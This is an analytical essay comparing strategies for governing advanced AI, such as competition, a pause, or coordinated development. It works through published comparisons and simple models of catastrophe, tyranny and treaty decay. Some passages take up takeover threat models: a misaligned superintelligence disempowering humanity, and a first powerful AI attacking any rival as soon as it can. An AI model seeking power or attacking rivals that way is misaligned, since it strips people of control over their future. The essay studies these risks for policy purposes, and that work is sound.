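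Powers could also expire. Roman dictators traditionally held office for at most six months, until Sulla and then Caesar ignored the limit. Any expiry date written in law has the same weakness, because it depends on someone being strong enough to remove an official who won't leave. Buterin's weekly permits are harder to ignore, since they run out without anyone having to enforce them. Engineers could also build chips that stop needing permits after ten years, so that the bodies would lose their power even if they wanted to keep it. But if the danger lasted longer than that, the world would no longer be able to stop the chips by withholding permits when it still needed to.

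### When concentration is the greater danger

Suppose a central authority lowers the chance of extinction by $\Delta x$ and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by $\Delta t$, and that such a tyranny would lose a fraction $L$ of the future's value. Concentrating power is the worse choice when

$$L\,\Delta t > \Delta x.$$

An authority that lowers the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points but raises the risk of tyranny by 8 points does more harm than good if tyranny would lose 90% of the future's value ($0.9 \times 8 = 7.2$), but not if it would lose half ($0.5 \times 8 = 4$). Nobody can measure these numbers, but we can more easily identify what changes them.

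As long as only a few companies can train the most dangerous models, and two governments can reach nearly all of those companies, a jointly held brake can provide much of the safety. Giving one body its own superintelligence, an automated army and control of the brake would add a lot to $\Delta t$ but comparatively little to $\Delta x$. Concentrating power is then probably the greater danger, provided the rivals can agree on a brake. If they can't, the alternative to a central authority is an unrestrained race or deterrence by sabotage, and $\Delta x$ could be much larger.

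The case for many centres of power is also weaker if a small group with ordinary computers could kill everyone and no defence would work in time. Limits on large data centres would then be useless, and even a rather oppressive authority might be better than none. Bostrom warns that such an authority would take years to build, while there might be only days of warning. Governments would probably be too late if they waited for proof, but if they acted sooner they might build a tyranny to stop a weapon that nobody was ever going to invent. Better defences against plagues and cyberattacks would make that choice less urgent, and governments could build them without first settling who should rule.

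## The comparisons published so far

Several groups have compared whole strategies for advanced AI. Their rankings differ, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is and partly because they compare different options. All the rankings rest on judgement, since nobody can try each strategy in turn and compare the results.

### Alignment difficulty against time

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024), from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, compares three strategies. In Cooperative Development, several developers keep developing AI under national and international rules, and the more trustworthy ones use their lead to build defences against dangerous AI. In Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races for dominance. In a Global Moratorium, all countries stop developing AI above a certain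 level of capability.

The best strategy depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard alignment is, both of which are unknown. Transformative AI means AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment difficulty is rated on a scale from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, today's methods are good enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental, such as reading a model's intentions from its internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, they need a fundamentally new approach, or the problem has no solution.

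| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stricter oversight; perhaps Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
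| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least for the first ten years or so | Cooperative Development |

If transformative AI is decades away, regulation can mature and researchers may find a safer kind of AI, so Cooperative Development is the best path however hard alignment is. If transformative AI is close and alignment is easy, the main worry is misuse by criminals or hostile states, which a dominant government could prevent. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody can control the result.

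Martin and colleagues judged outcomes against goals ranked by priority. A strategy should first prevent extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, then prevent permanent authoritarian rule, and only then keep the future open to moral progress. They didn't try to cover every economic problem, and they left wasted resources out of the ranking.

Martin and colleagues also considered how easily governments could change course. Governments can move from Cooperative Development to a moratorium by gradually tightening the rules, or they can switch to a national race. A race destroys the trust that the other two strategies need. A moratorium can give way to Cooperative Development, although chips may have accumulated in the meantime. Martin and colleagues treat Cooperative Development as the default because it carries the fewest risks of its own. A race concentrates power in one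 actor, who could be corrupted, and a moratorium gives up potentially huge benefits. They count the flexibility of Cooperative Development as another advantage.

However, the default is not the best option anywhere in the left-hand column, and many forecasters would now place us there. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published in the summer, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research.

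The grid assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them. Martin and colleagues apply the first assumption inconsistently. They rule out Cooperative Development when time is very short because countries would be too tempted to race or break their promises. But a moratorium would face the same temptation, and they consider it the hardest of the three to bring about.

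Each cell also treats the difficulty of alignment as known, and uncertainty about it can change which path is best. Suppose, with invented values, that there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, Cooperative Development is worth 100 and a moratorium 90, because of the delay. If it is hard, they are worth 10 and 70. On average, Cooperative Development is worth 82 and the moratorium 86, so the moratorium is the better choice even though it is worse in the more likely case.

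But a failed moratorium might slow careful developers more than reckless ones. If a failed attempt is worth only 50, governments should try for a moratorium only when they have at least an 89% chance of success. In the online discussion of the study, one of its authors accepted that allowing for uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more, but called a half-successful one "the worst of all worlds". The grid doesn't account for uncertainty or for the harm a failed attempt might do, and these would shift the comparison in opposite directions.

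### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher rated their four scenarios for the danger of catastrophic misuse, war between great powers, lock-in of a harmful regime or set of values, and AI disempowering humanity.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
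| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In its 2026 summary, MIRI argues that a national project would race to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to steer it, and would give other powers a reason to attack. MIRI considers light regulation a little less provocative, but says companies would probably release powerful models that terrorists could use. Sabotage, in its view, might stop countries from racing for dominance, but they could still build dangerous AI for economic reasons.

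The halt does at least as well as every other scenario in every column. Weighting the dangers differently therefore can't change the winner, and neither can deleting the loss-of-control column. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict has to dispute the ratings or point to something the ratings leave out.

The published comparisons leave out quite a lot. Barnett and Scher list the halt's drawbacks separately, including that it is difficult to implement and delays the benefits of AI. How much those drawbacks matter depends on whether MIRI is right that superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. A halt that cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 10% would be worth having even if the delay lost half of the future's value. If it cut the chance only from 12% to 8%, it would not be worth losing 5% of that value.

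The same belief explains why MIRI sees so little to gain from winning a race. Even if the United States reached superintelligence first, MIRI expects that the AI would eventually hold the power. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would lower the national project's first rating and also expect a large benefit if the project succeeded.

The essay *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* interprets the MIRI report as showing that a halt depends on the fewest conditions. But a plan with fewer conditions can still be less likely to succeed if each one is harder to meet. A plan with five independent conditions, each 90% likely to be met, has a 59% chance of success, while a plan with two, each 60% likely, has a 36% chance. A halt would need an agreement between Washington and Beijing, which counts as one condition but would be hard to reach.

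None of the four scenarios has the great powers continuing to build more capable AI together under a shared limit. A halt rates better than three kinds of competition, but the ratings don't compare it with coordinated development, a comparison that two governments able to agree on either would want.

### Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project does make that comparison. It calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and sets it beside four others. In Plan B, the United States tries to hold China back, by sabotage if necessary. In Plan C, the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety. The project wrote its alignment notes largely for this case, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes them as advice to a responsible frontier company. Plan D is a race to superintelligence. Plan S is a worldwide shutdown of frontier development.

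Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A gives something like its proposal a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens, but thinks every alternative is worse. In the surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10%. So a typical researcher considers our present course safer than Kokotajlo considers the plan he prefers. People disagree about how dangerous AI is by more than some of them think the plans differ in risk, so it is misleading to compare one group's estimate for its preferred plan with another group's estimate for a rival plan.

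Plan S is the closest competitor to Plan A. The version that Plan A considers most attractive halts progress for at least three to five years, then lets it resume much more slowly than Plan A would. Plan A also includes a pause, which comes later and can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The main difference is therefore how capable AI is during the long wait. Under Plan S it is roughly as capable as when the halt began, while under Plan A it outperforms top human experts.

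One author prefers Plan A mainly because the agreement might not last, and puts the chance that it dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40%, with wide error bars. If it collapsed after three years, increasingly capable AIs would already have done a lot of useful safety research under Plan A, while Plan S would have given people more time but produced much less research. Better AI might also help governments maintain the agreement, though the author isn't confident of that. If the agreement were very likely to last, the author would consider the plans close, with Plan S possibly better.

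The estimate counts against both plans. If the risk stays constant at 37.5% every five years, an agreement has a 39% chance of still working properly after ten years, which is how long Plan A needs it to last, and about a 10% chance after 25. The risk might well fall once inspectors are in place and both governments are used to them, but a plan shouldn't depend on that.

Supporters of Plan S reply that it is much simpler. Plan A requires officials to keep deciding which new model is safe enough, and a wrong decision could be fatal. Officials following Plan S would say no until there is very strong agreement that the answer should be yes. *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* makes this case and adds that political momentum already favours a shutdown.

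A commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how those decisions might go. An Indian company publishes a harmless-looking paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined over concerns about a floating data centre harming fish. By the time it speaks to its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over software that seems fine. The commenter doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half in this way, and preferred destroying chips and the factories that make them.

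The story is invented, but it identifies a real weakness. Inspectors can enforce a fixed limit more easily than a series of fine judgements. The story is much less persuasive as an argument that a fixed limit would last, since the same distracted politicians would have to keep it in place. Another critic of the AI Futures Project likes its openness about research but objects that the deal has no decision procedures. It is hard to see what would happen if Washington thought a model was safe and Beijing didn't.

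A longer halt also needs a purpose. One commenter hoped that the next hundred years might bring the world as much democracy and peace as Europe has gained since 1926. Another wanted to use the time to make people intelligent enough to handle the problem better. A Plan A co-author replied that raising the world's intelligence by three standard deviations, or about 45 IQ points, would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly. At the rate of decay estimated above, an agreement would have about a 2% chance of working properly for that long.

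Plan A has its own problem if the deal fails, because the world would have many more chips by then. *Plan A by AI 2040* discusses the possibility that, without the plan, a shortage of computing power would have prevented a fast intelligence explosion. In that case, Plan A could create the danger it was meant to avoid. The post questions whether speed is a major cause of risk, since people would also know more about alignment by then. Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since the deal began if it breaks down. A government that had just decided to race would be unlikely to do this willingly, so the data centres would have to be built where the other side could destroy them.

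The AI Futures Project also put unequal effort into its options. One author said that the short scenarios for the other plans are less detailed than the one for Plan A, and that the Plan S scenario ends without a definite outcome. The Plan A scenario benefits from assuming that the American government makes only good decisions. The project has been open about how close the comparison is, and in the same discussion one member wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

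### Five futures without a winner

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five futures without ranking them. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and wanted to give policymakers varied scenarios for testing their ideas. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and each has two endings.

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors down to nine yes-or-no questions. One is whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and asked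 outside experts for criticism.

You can't tell how likely good and bad endings are by counting them, because the researchers left out worlds in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale. They did so because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though they didn't consider such worlds unlikely.

In the first scenario, "The Plateau", AI progress has stalled by late 2026 and many developers sell small, cheap models. In the pleasant ending, every phone has useful AI and people have enough time to adapt. In the other, a leading company makes a breakthrough and another company releases a similar model for anyone to download. Somebody removes its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking overwhelms small businesses and local governments. In this scenario, whether competition among many developers turns out well depends on how fast AI improves and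 how well people have prepared.

AI progress sped up in 2026, so the plateau hasn't arrived by the date in the scenario. The scenario wasn't a forecast, but it now deserves less attention. *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by Britain's Government Office for Science, is a more recent set of scenarios meant to help officials with the same kind of planning.

A policymaker could use such scenarios to look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. A long halt would sacrifice a lot if AI was going to stall anyway, whereas having the ability to call a halt would sacrifice much less and might still prove useful. Rankings tend to hide such choices because they identify the best plan under only one view of the future.

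### One label, several plans

The studies use similar words for different things, so their verdicts don't line up until each option has been matched to a path.

| Option | Who proposed or rated it | Closest path |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Development | Martin and colleagues | Between multipolar competition and coordinated development |
| Strategic Advantage, US National Project | Martin and colleagues; Barnett and Scher | Multipolar competition, aimed at ending it by winning |
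| Light-Touch | Barnett and Scher | Multipolar competition |
| Threat of Sabotage, Plan B | Barnett and Scher; AI Futures Project | Multipolar competition, slowed by force or threats |
| Plan C | AI Futures Project | Multipolar competition, with pacing by the leader |
| Plan D | AI Futures Project | Multipolar competition |
| Global Moratorium, Off Switch and Halt, Plan S | All three groups | Pause |
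| Plan A | AI Futures Project | Coordinated development, with a pause along the way |

Cooperative Development causes the most confusion. It sounds like Plan A, but it has no shared ceiling on capability, and some versions rely mostly on transparency rules and voluntary commitments. Martin and colleagues give Buterin's defensive acceleration as an example. Barnett and Scher discuss the same idea under Light-Touch and doubt it would work, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. The default in Martin and colleagues' study is therefore close to what Barnett and Scher call "extremely unsafe".

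The comparisons agree more than their labels suggest. Martin and colleagues would choose a moratorium if alignment were very hard and time fairly short, which is roughly what MIRI believes. It would be a mistake to cite Martin and colleagues' preference for "cooperation" as evidence for Plan A, or MIRI's low opinion of Light-Touch as evidence against treaties.

### When superintelligence isn't close

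All these rankings change if superintelligence is far away or much less powerful than its builders hope. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this the strongest and loudest objection to the plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, for example, found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. He described a gulf between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people like him who don't.

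If he is right, the ordering roughly reverses. Light regulation delivers the benefits soonest, while a halt or a shared ceiling holds back useful technology to prevent something that wasn't going to happen. Rapid progress in 2026 has made it harder to argue that superintelligence is decades away. It has done less to settle the other half of the objection, since even a superintelligence might need years to build the factories and weapons needed to overpower everyone else.

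### Evidence from war games and surveys

Very little outside evidence bears on these comparisons. War games come closest, because people playing governments have to react to one another. In the debate over Plan S, one participant reported that a group had run several war games about a long international slowdown, and that the arrangement often broke down. In MIRI's games, America and China often sabotage each other while both continue developing AI.

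These reports give only modest support to the worry that agreements decay. If an agreement broke down in eight games out of ten, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 44% and 97%. The players also tend to be people who already think a lot about AI risk, and the games compress years of politics into a few hours. A player can break a treaty out of boredom without facing the political or military consequences that a government might.

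Most surveys haven't had people compare competition, a pause and coordination. The people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence weren't a representative sample, and the statement didn't include a shared ceiling as an alternative to a ban. Polls that find widespread worry about AI don't show which remedy people would accept. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment couldn't make a binding agreement.

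A better test wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers could run the same war game a few hundred times, randomly assigning some groups a complete halt and others a ceiling that rises by agreement, with identical inspectors and identical temptations to cheat. Even with amateur players, the results would show whether a simple ban outlasts a complicated bargain. Plan A and the critiques of it currently rely on guesses about this.

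## Whether a fragmented world ranks in the middle

People who prefer a fragmented, competitive world to catastrophe can point out that everyone in it is alive and keeps some control over their AIs and governments. They can also change course, since countries that race this year can sign an agreement next year. The case for ranking this world below coordinated progress is that racing adds danger and waste, much of which rivals could avoid by agreeing on a pace while still competing for customers. Rivals could also agree to change nothing, so the best possible agreement can't be worse than no agreement.

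But the agreement governments can negotiate and enforce may be far from the best possible one, and whoever enforces it may abuse their power. The ability to change course is also worth little if people rarely use it in time.

### Two ways out of competition

Suppose, for illustration, that each year of competition has a 1% chance ($d$) of ending in catastrophe and a 3% chance ($c$) of turning into coordination, and that neither change is reversible. After $n$ years, a fraction $0.96^n$ of the worlds that started in competition are still competing. A quarter of the others have ended in catastrophe.

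| Years | Catastrophe | Coordinated | Still competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 25% | 66% |
| 20 | 14% | 42% | 44% |
| 50 | 22% | 65% | 13% |
| In the end | 25% | 75% | 0% |

In general, the share that eventually ends in catastrophe is $d/(c+d)$, so doubling the chance of agreement helps as much as halving the danger. Either would cut the share from 25% to about 14%.

If catastrophe is worth 0 and the years of competition themselves count for little, competition is worth

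$$V_{\text{comp}} = \frac{c}{c+d}\,V_{\text{coord}},$$

or 75 if coordination is worth 100. This is a weighted average of the two ends, so it has to lie between them whatever $c$ and $d$ are. The middle rank is then a consequence of assuming that competition has only these two exits, and no evidence about AI went into it. The calculation treats competition purely as a place that people pass through. Forethought has a word, "viatopia", for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. A stage that ends in catastrophe a quarter of the time is a poor example of one.

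Competition can also rank in the middle while being only slightly better than catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race between two countries, one six months behind the other, using the AI Futures Project's pessimistic figures. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in about a year and a half. If the chance of an agreement is 3% a year, the chance of reaching one in that time is less than 5%.

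The chance of agreement is unlikely to stay constant either. It is close to zero in the Preemption world of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where neither state will stop. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, which could make the chance jump. If the chance were 3% a year for ten years and then fell to zero, while the danger of catastrophe stayed at 1% a year, three quarters of competitive worlds would end in catastrophe, compared with one quarter if the chance of agreement stayed at 3%.

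### A winner, a tyrant or something worse

Gan's race has an exit that the simple model lacks. About a fifth of the time, one country finishes safely, and what happens next depends on the winner. It might share its power or rule everyone else forever. A permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe by the usual definition, but it needs an exit of its own here because it could be better or worse than extinction. If competition has a yearly chance $t$ of ending in a state worth $T$, its value becomes

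$$V_{\text{comp}} = \frac{c\,V_{\text{coord}} + t\,T}{c+d+t}.$$

As long as $T$ is between 0 and 100, competition stays in the middle. It can rank above coordination only if the new exit leads to a better outcome than coordination does. If that exit were as likely as agreement, at 3% a year, it would have to be worth more than about 133 to offset the danger along the way.

Competition can rank below extinction if $T$ is negative, as it would be if conflict between AIs led to a world of vast suffering. Suppose such a world is ten times as bad as coordination is good. A yearly chance of 0.3%, or about 7% in the long run, is then enough to cancel out everything good that competition might lead to. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, one person's ordering of twelve possible end states, places two worlds of suffering below the death of everyone. Nobody can estimate these chances well, but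 "anything is better than extinction" depends on both values and probabilities, and someone who worries mainly about extreme suffering might reasonably reject it.

### Competition that lasts

A fragmented world might also be a good long-term outcome. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers futures in which many AIs reach a rough equilibrium, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* criticises most scenarios with fast AI progress for leaning heavily towards a single centre of power.

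Let each year of competition be worth $u$ and each year of coordination $v$. Coordination needn't last forever, so give it a yearly chance $h$ of ending in something worth nothing, such as extinction or an equally bad tyranny. Coordination is then worth $v/h$ in total, and competition is worth

$$V_{\text{comp}} = \frac{u + c\,V_{\text{coord}}}{c+d}.$$

Competition is the better of the two when

$$\frac{u}{d} > \frac{v}{h}.$$

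The chance of moving between competition and coordination no longer affects their ranking, which depends only on how good a year is in each, divided by the yearly risk of losing everything. If coordination carries a 0.1% yearly risk and competition 1%, a year of competition has to be ten times as good as a year of coordination for the two to rank equally. If people live equally well in both, competition ranks higher only if its yearly risk is lower.

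The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that a world with many superintelligences would be safer than a world with one. If each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI will probably be hostile, but about a tenth of a large population will be on humanity's side. People could then survive as part of a coalition, as small states do. They make an exception for persistent conflict, in which people might die as bystanders.

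The argument works only if people can survive with a tenth of the AIs on their side. If they needed at least a fifth, a single AI would still give them a 10% chance, but the chance that twenty or more of a hundred independently built AIs are aligned is only about 0.2%, because the aligned share of a large group tends to be close to the 10% average. Developers also use similar methods, so their AIs may all turn out aligned or all hostile.

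Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work out when such a world could last. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks any potential rival as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time},$$

where the lag is how much later the second AI arrives. If the second AI arrives 30 days after the first and needs 10 days to prepare its defences, both survive only if an attack takes more than 40 days to plan and carry out. With illustrative guesses in which the lag is months and attacks take days, the chance that one AI ends up alone is at least 92%. An AI that could bargain, or didn't seek power, might behave differently. But the condition is hard to meet when AI improves quickly, which is when the choice between competition and coordination matters most.

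Competition could also become safer without an agreement about pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how long companies would take to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. If every company published its findings immediately, they would slow to the 69-month pace even without the rule, because nobody could get ahead and each company would bear the whole danger its research added by advancing everyone's models. But real companies keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. The model also leaves out terrorists, who could use the published findings too.

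### Coordination that goes wrong

A shared limit can still allow a lot of danger. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, that governments cap each company's existential risk at 1% a month. In a companion paper, Gan calculates that this risk would add up to about 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. At that level, the agreed world would be far more dangerous than the competitive world in the simple model, where the risk is 1% a year. The cap is a maximum, and the actual risk should fall as safety research accumulates. But if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the total danger, because developers would eventually train the same models and people would live with each one for longer.

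The danger of tyranny is harder to assign to one path, because competition may lead to coordination anyway. Suppose coordination has the same chance $\tau$ of ending in tyranny whether the rivals coordinate now or later. The risk lowers the value of both paths, but competition is still worth three quarters as much as coordination. If tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, coordination has negative value once $\tau$ passes 50%. The ranking then reverses, with catastrophe first, competition still in the middle and coordination last.

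For competition to come out on top, coordinating later has to be safer than coordinating now. If waiting removes the risk of tyranny completely, and tyranny is worth nothing, the order reverses when

$$\tau > \frac{d}{c+d}.$$

Waiting is the better choice only if coordinating now is more likely to end in tyranny than waiting is to end in catastrophe. The table gives the lowest risk of tyranny at which waiting is better, with $d=1\%$ and $c=3\%$.

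| Value of tyranny (a good future is 100) | Coordinating later carries no risk of tyranny | Coordinating later carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 35% |
| 0 | 25% | 32.5% |
| −100 | 12.5% | 20% |

It is unclear whether waiting helps. In the meantime, governments might learn how to share power safely, and more countries might gain a say. But an agreement signed before anyone has an automated army leaves more people able to refuse orders. If coordinating later is more dangerous than coordinating now, the table doesn't support waiting, and the case for an early agreement is stronger.

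### A pause that may lapse

A pause fits into the model as a temporary state with its own exits. Suppose that it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe to 0.2% and leaves the chance of moving to coordination at 3%, but has a 5% yearly chance of lapsing back into the race. Its value is then

$$V_{\text{pause}} = \frac{0.03\times100 + 0.05\times75}{0.03+0.05+0.002} \approx 82,$$

which puts it between competition, at 75, and coordination, at 100.

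If nobody uses the pause to negotiate, its value falls to 72, slightly below the value of carrying on. Such a pause only postpones the race and adds a small risk of its own, unless safety research makes the later race less dangerous. A pause can also make the later race more dangerous. If negotiations continue at the original rate, a pause does more harm than good when the resumed race has a yearly risk above about 1.8%, compared with 1% before. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of an interview with the philosopher, describes one way this might happen, in which a moratorium leaves many developers crowded just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

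Something similar happened with nuclear testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their tests in late 1958. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes the moratorium as fragile from the start because the weapons establishments pushed hard to resume. The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests, reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and nuclear testing* that the two superpowers carried out over 250 tests in the 16 months before the October 1962 crisis, more than in the previous 16 years.

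That burst doesn't prove that the moratorium led to more testing. It averages a little over 60 tests a year over the four years since testing had stopped, and the confrontation over Berlin would have encouraged testing anyway. After the crisis, the three countries agreed to ban all tests except those underground, and underground testing then increased. So the pause gave way to a more intense race, which led to partial coordination only after a dangerous crisis.

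For AI, the chance of a lapse might grow as a pause continues. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, both stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. A secret project run by the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen technology if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to work faster the longer the pause lasts, which costs more, and eventually the countries would rather race than pay for inspections.

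With Gan's invented payoffs, this happens after about 19 months, whereas Plan A calls for a five-year pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 32, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. At the original cost, it also couldn't start if the follower had as many chips as the leader, because a cheat would then need only 4.4 months. Rivals may therefore find it harder to pause when they are level than when one is clearly ahead.

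The mechanism is more believable than the dates. Gan treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the model's projection the leader would restart and still finish first. The leader is also overtaken only because the number of chips keeps growing. A limit on chip production, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows, would delay or prevent this.

### Adding up the criteria

Each path should be scored as $(1-p)S$, where $p$ is the chance of catastrophe and $S$ is the value of surviving. Adding separate scores for control, risk, waste and welfare would give risk too little weight. If the four criteria counted equally and the maximum total were 10, a path that was certain to kill everyone would still score 7.5 if it had full marks for control, waste and welfare before then. To avoid counting any harm twice, $S$ should contain only welfare, which already reflects most waste, and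 whatever control is worth for its own sake.

This makes the choice of weights less important than it looks. Suppose competition has a 25% chance of catastrophe and coordination 5%. Competition is the better path only if surviving it is worth at least $0.95/0.75$, or about 1.27, times as much as surviving coordination. A weighted average can't rise by a larger percentage than the component that rises most, so competition must be at least 27% better on some component of $S$ for any set of weights to rank it above coordination.

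The weights matter if competition is much better in one respect. If it were 50% better at keeping power dispersed and 10% worse in every other way, someone would have to give dispersed power more than 61% of the total weight to prefer competition. A person whose main fear is a world government might do so, but most people probably wouldn't.

Competition's place above extinction is more secure than its place below coordination. Competition ranks above extinction under any positive weights, provided that no outcome in which humanity survives is worse than death. Competition and coordination are each better in some respects, so their order depends on the weights.

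Bostrom and colleagues ask how a person's priorities should change if superintelligence is coming, whatever those priorities are today, so they don't have to choose weights. For example, a catastrophic failure to coordinate seems more likely in that case than in ordinary politics, so everyone has reason to care more than they do now about the means of coordinating. This approach gives the direction in which priorities should change, but it doesn't rank the paths. Two people who start with very different priorities can both move towards coordination, and one of them may still prefer competition.

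If building superintelligence requires the support of most people, as Häggström argues and Ord more or less agrees, no gain in welfare can make up for the lack of that support. A race would fail this test unless most people wanted one. So would an agreement between two governments to build superintelligence together, however carefully they did it. A pause would at least leave time to ask people whether they want superintelligence built.

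### Achieving a path and attempting it

All these values assume that people manage to follow the path. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* puts decentralised superintelligence second out of twelve, above several more centralised worlds. But it looks at worlds a century or two from now, and argues that a decentralised world that has lasted that long presumably has good ways of preventing anarchy. Someone could accept this ranking and still think that aiming for decentralised superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

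*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* guesses that there is a two-thirds chance the leading project will try to dominate the world and a one-third chance it will try for an outcome with many powers.

| What the leading project attempts | Chance that it tries this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if it tries | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant power | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| Many powers | 33% | 75% | 25% |

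The remaining 58% is catastrophe. These figures don't show that persuading a project to share power would triple its chance of avoiding catastrophe, because governments are more likely to try sharing when their rivals are already cooperative and the technology is easier to control. The same government might do much worse than 75% if it tried sharing in a more hostile world.

An attempt at coordination is worth making if its chance of success $s$ is high enough, namely if

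$$s > \frac{V_{\text{race}} - V_{\text{fail}}}{V_{\text{success}} - V_{\text{fail}}},$$

where $V_{\text{fail}}$ is the value of the world after a failed attempt. Gan's simulations give some idea of the sizes involved. If both countries race, the chance of survival is 20%. If both pause for two years and continue their safety research, it is 93%. But if the leader adopts a ceiling on monthly risk while the follower races on, it falls to 3%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and the follower then draws level with models that are just as powerful and less safe.

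With those numbers, and counting only survival, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 19%. If failure instead means that the leader must follow a rule that its researchers may use only older models, the chance of survival is 13% and the threshold falls to about 9%. If failure means that the leader pauses alone for a year and then resumes, the chance of survival is 71%, so even a failed attempt is much better than racing. A short pause keeps the leader in front, while the ceiling lets the follower catch up at the worst moment.

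The thresholds are low mainly because the race in these simulations is so deadly. In the milder transition model, competition is worth 75 and coordination 100. If a failed attempt at coordination left a race worth 60, the attempt would need a 37.5% chance of success to match competition. Gan's figure for the two-year pause also assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If both projects ran to completion, the chance of survival would be 21% even with the pause.

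How an attempt fails therefore matters about as much as how likely it is to fail. A government can avoid the worst of these failures by accepting long-term limits only if inspectors confirm that its rival has accepted them too.
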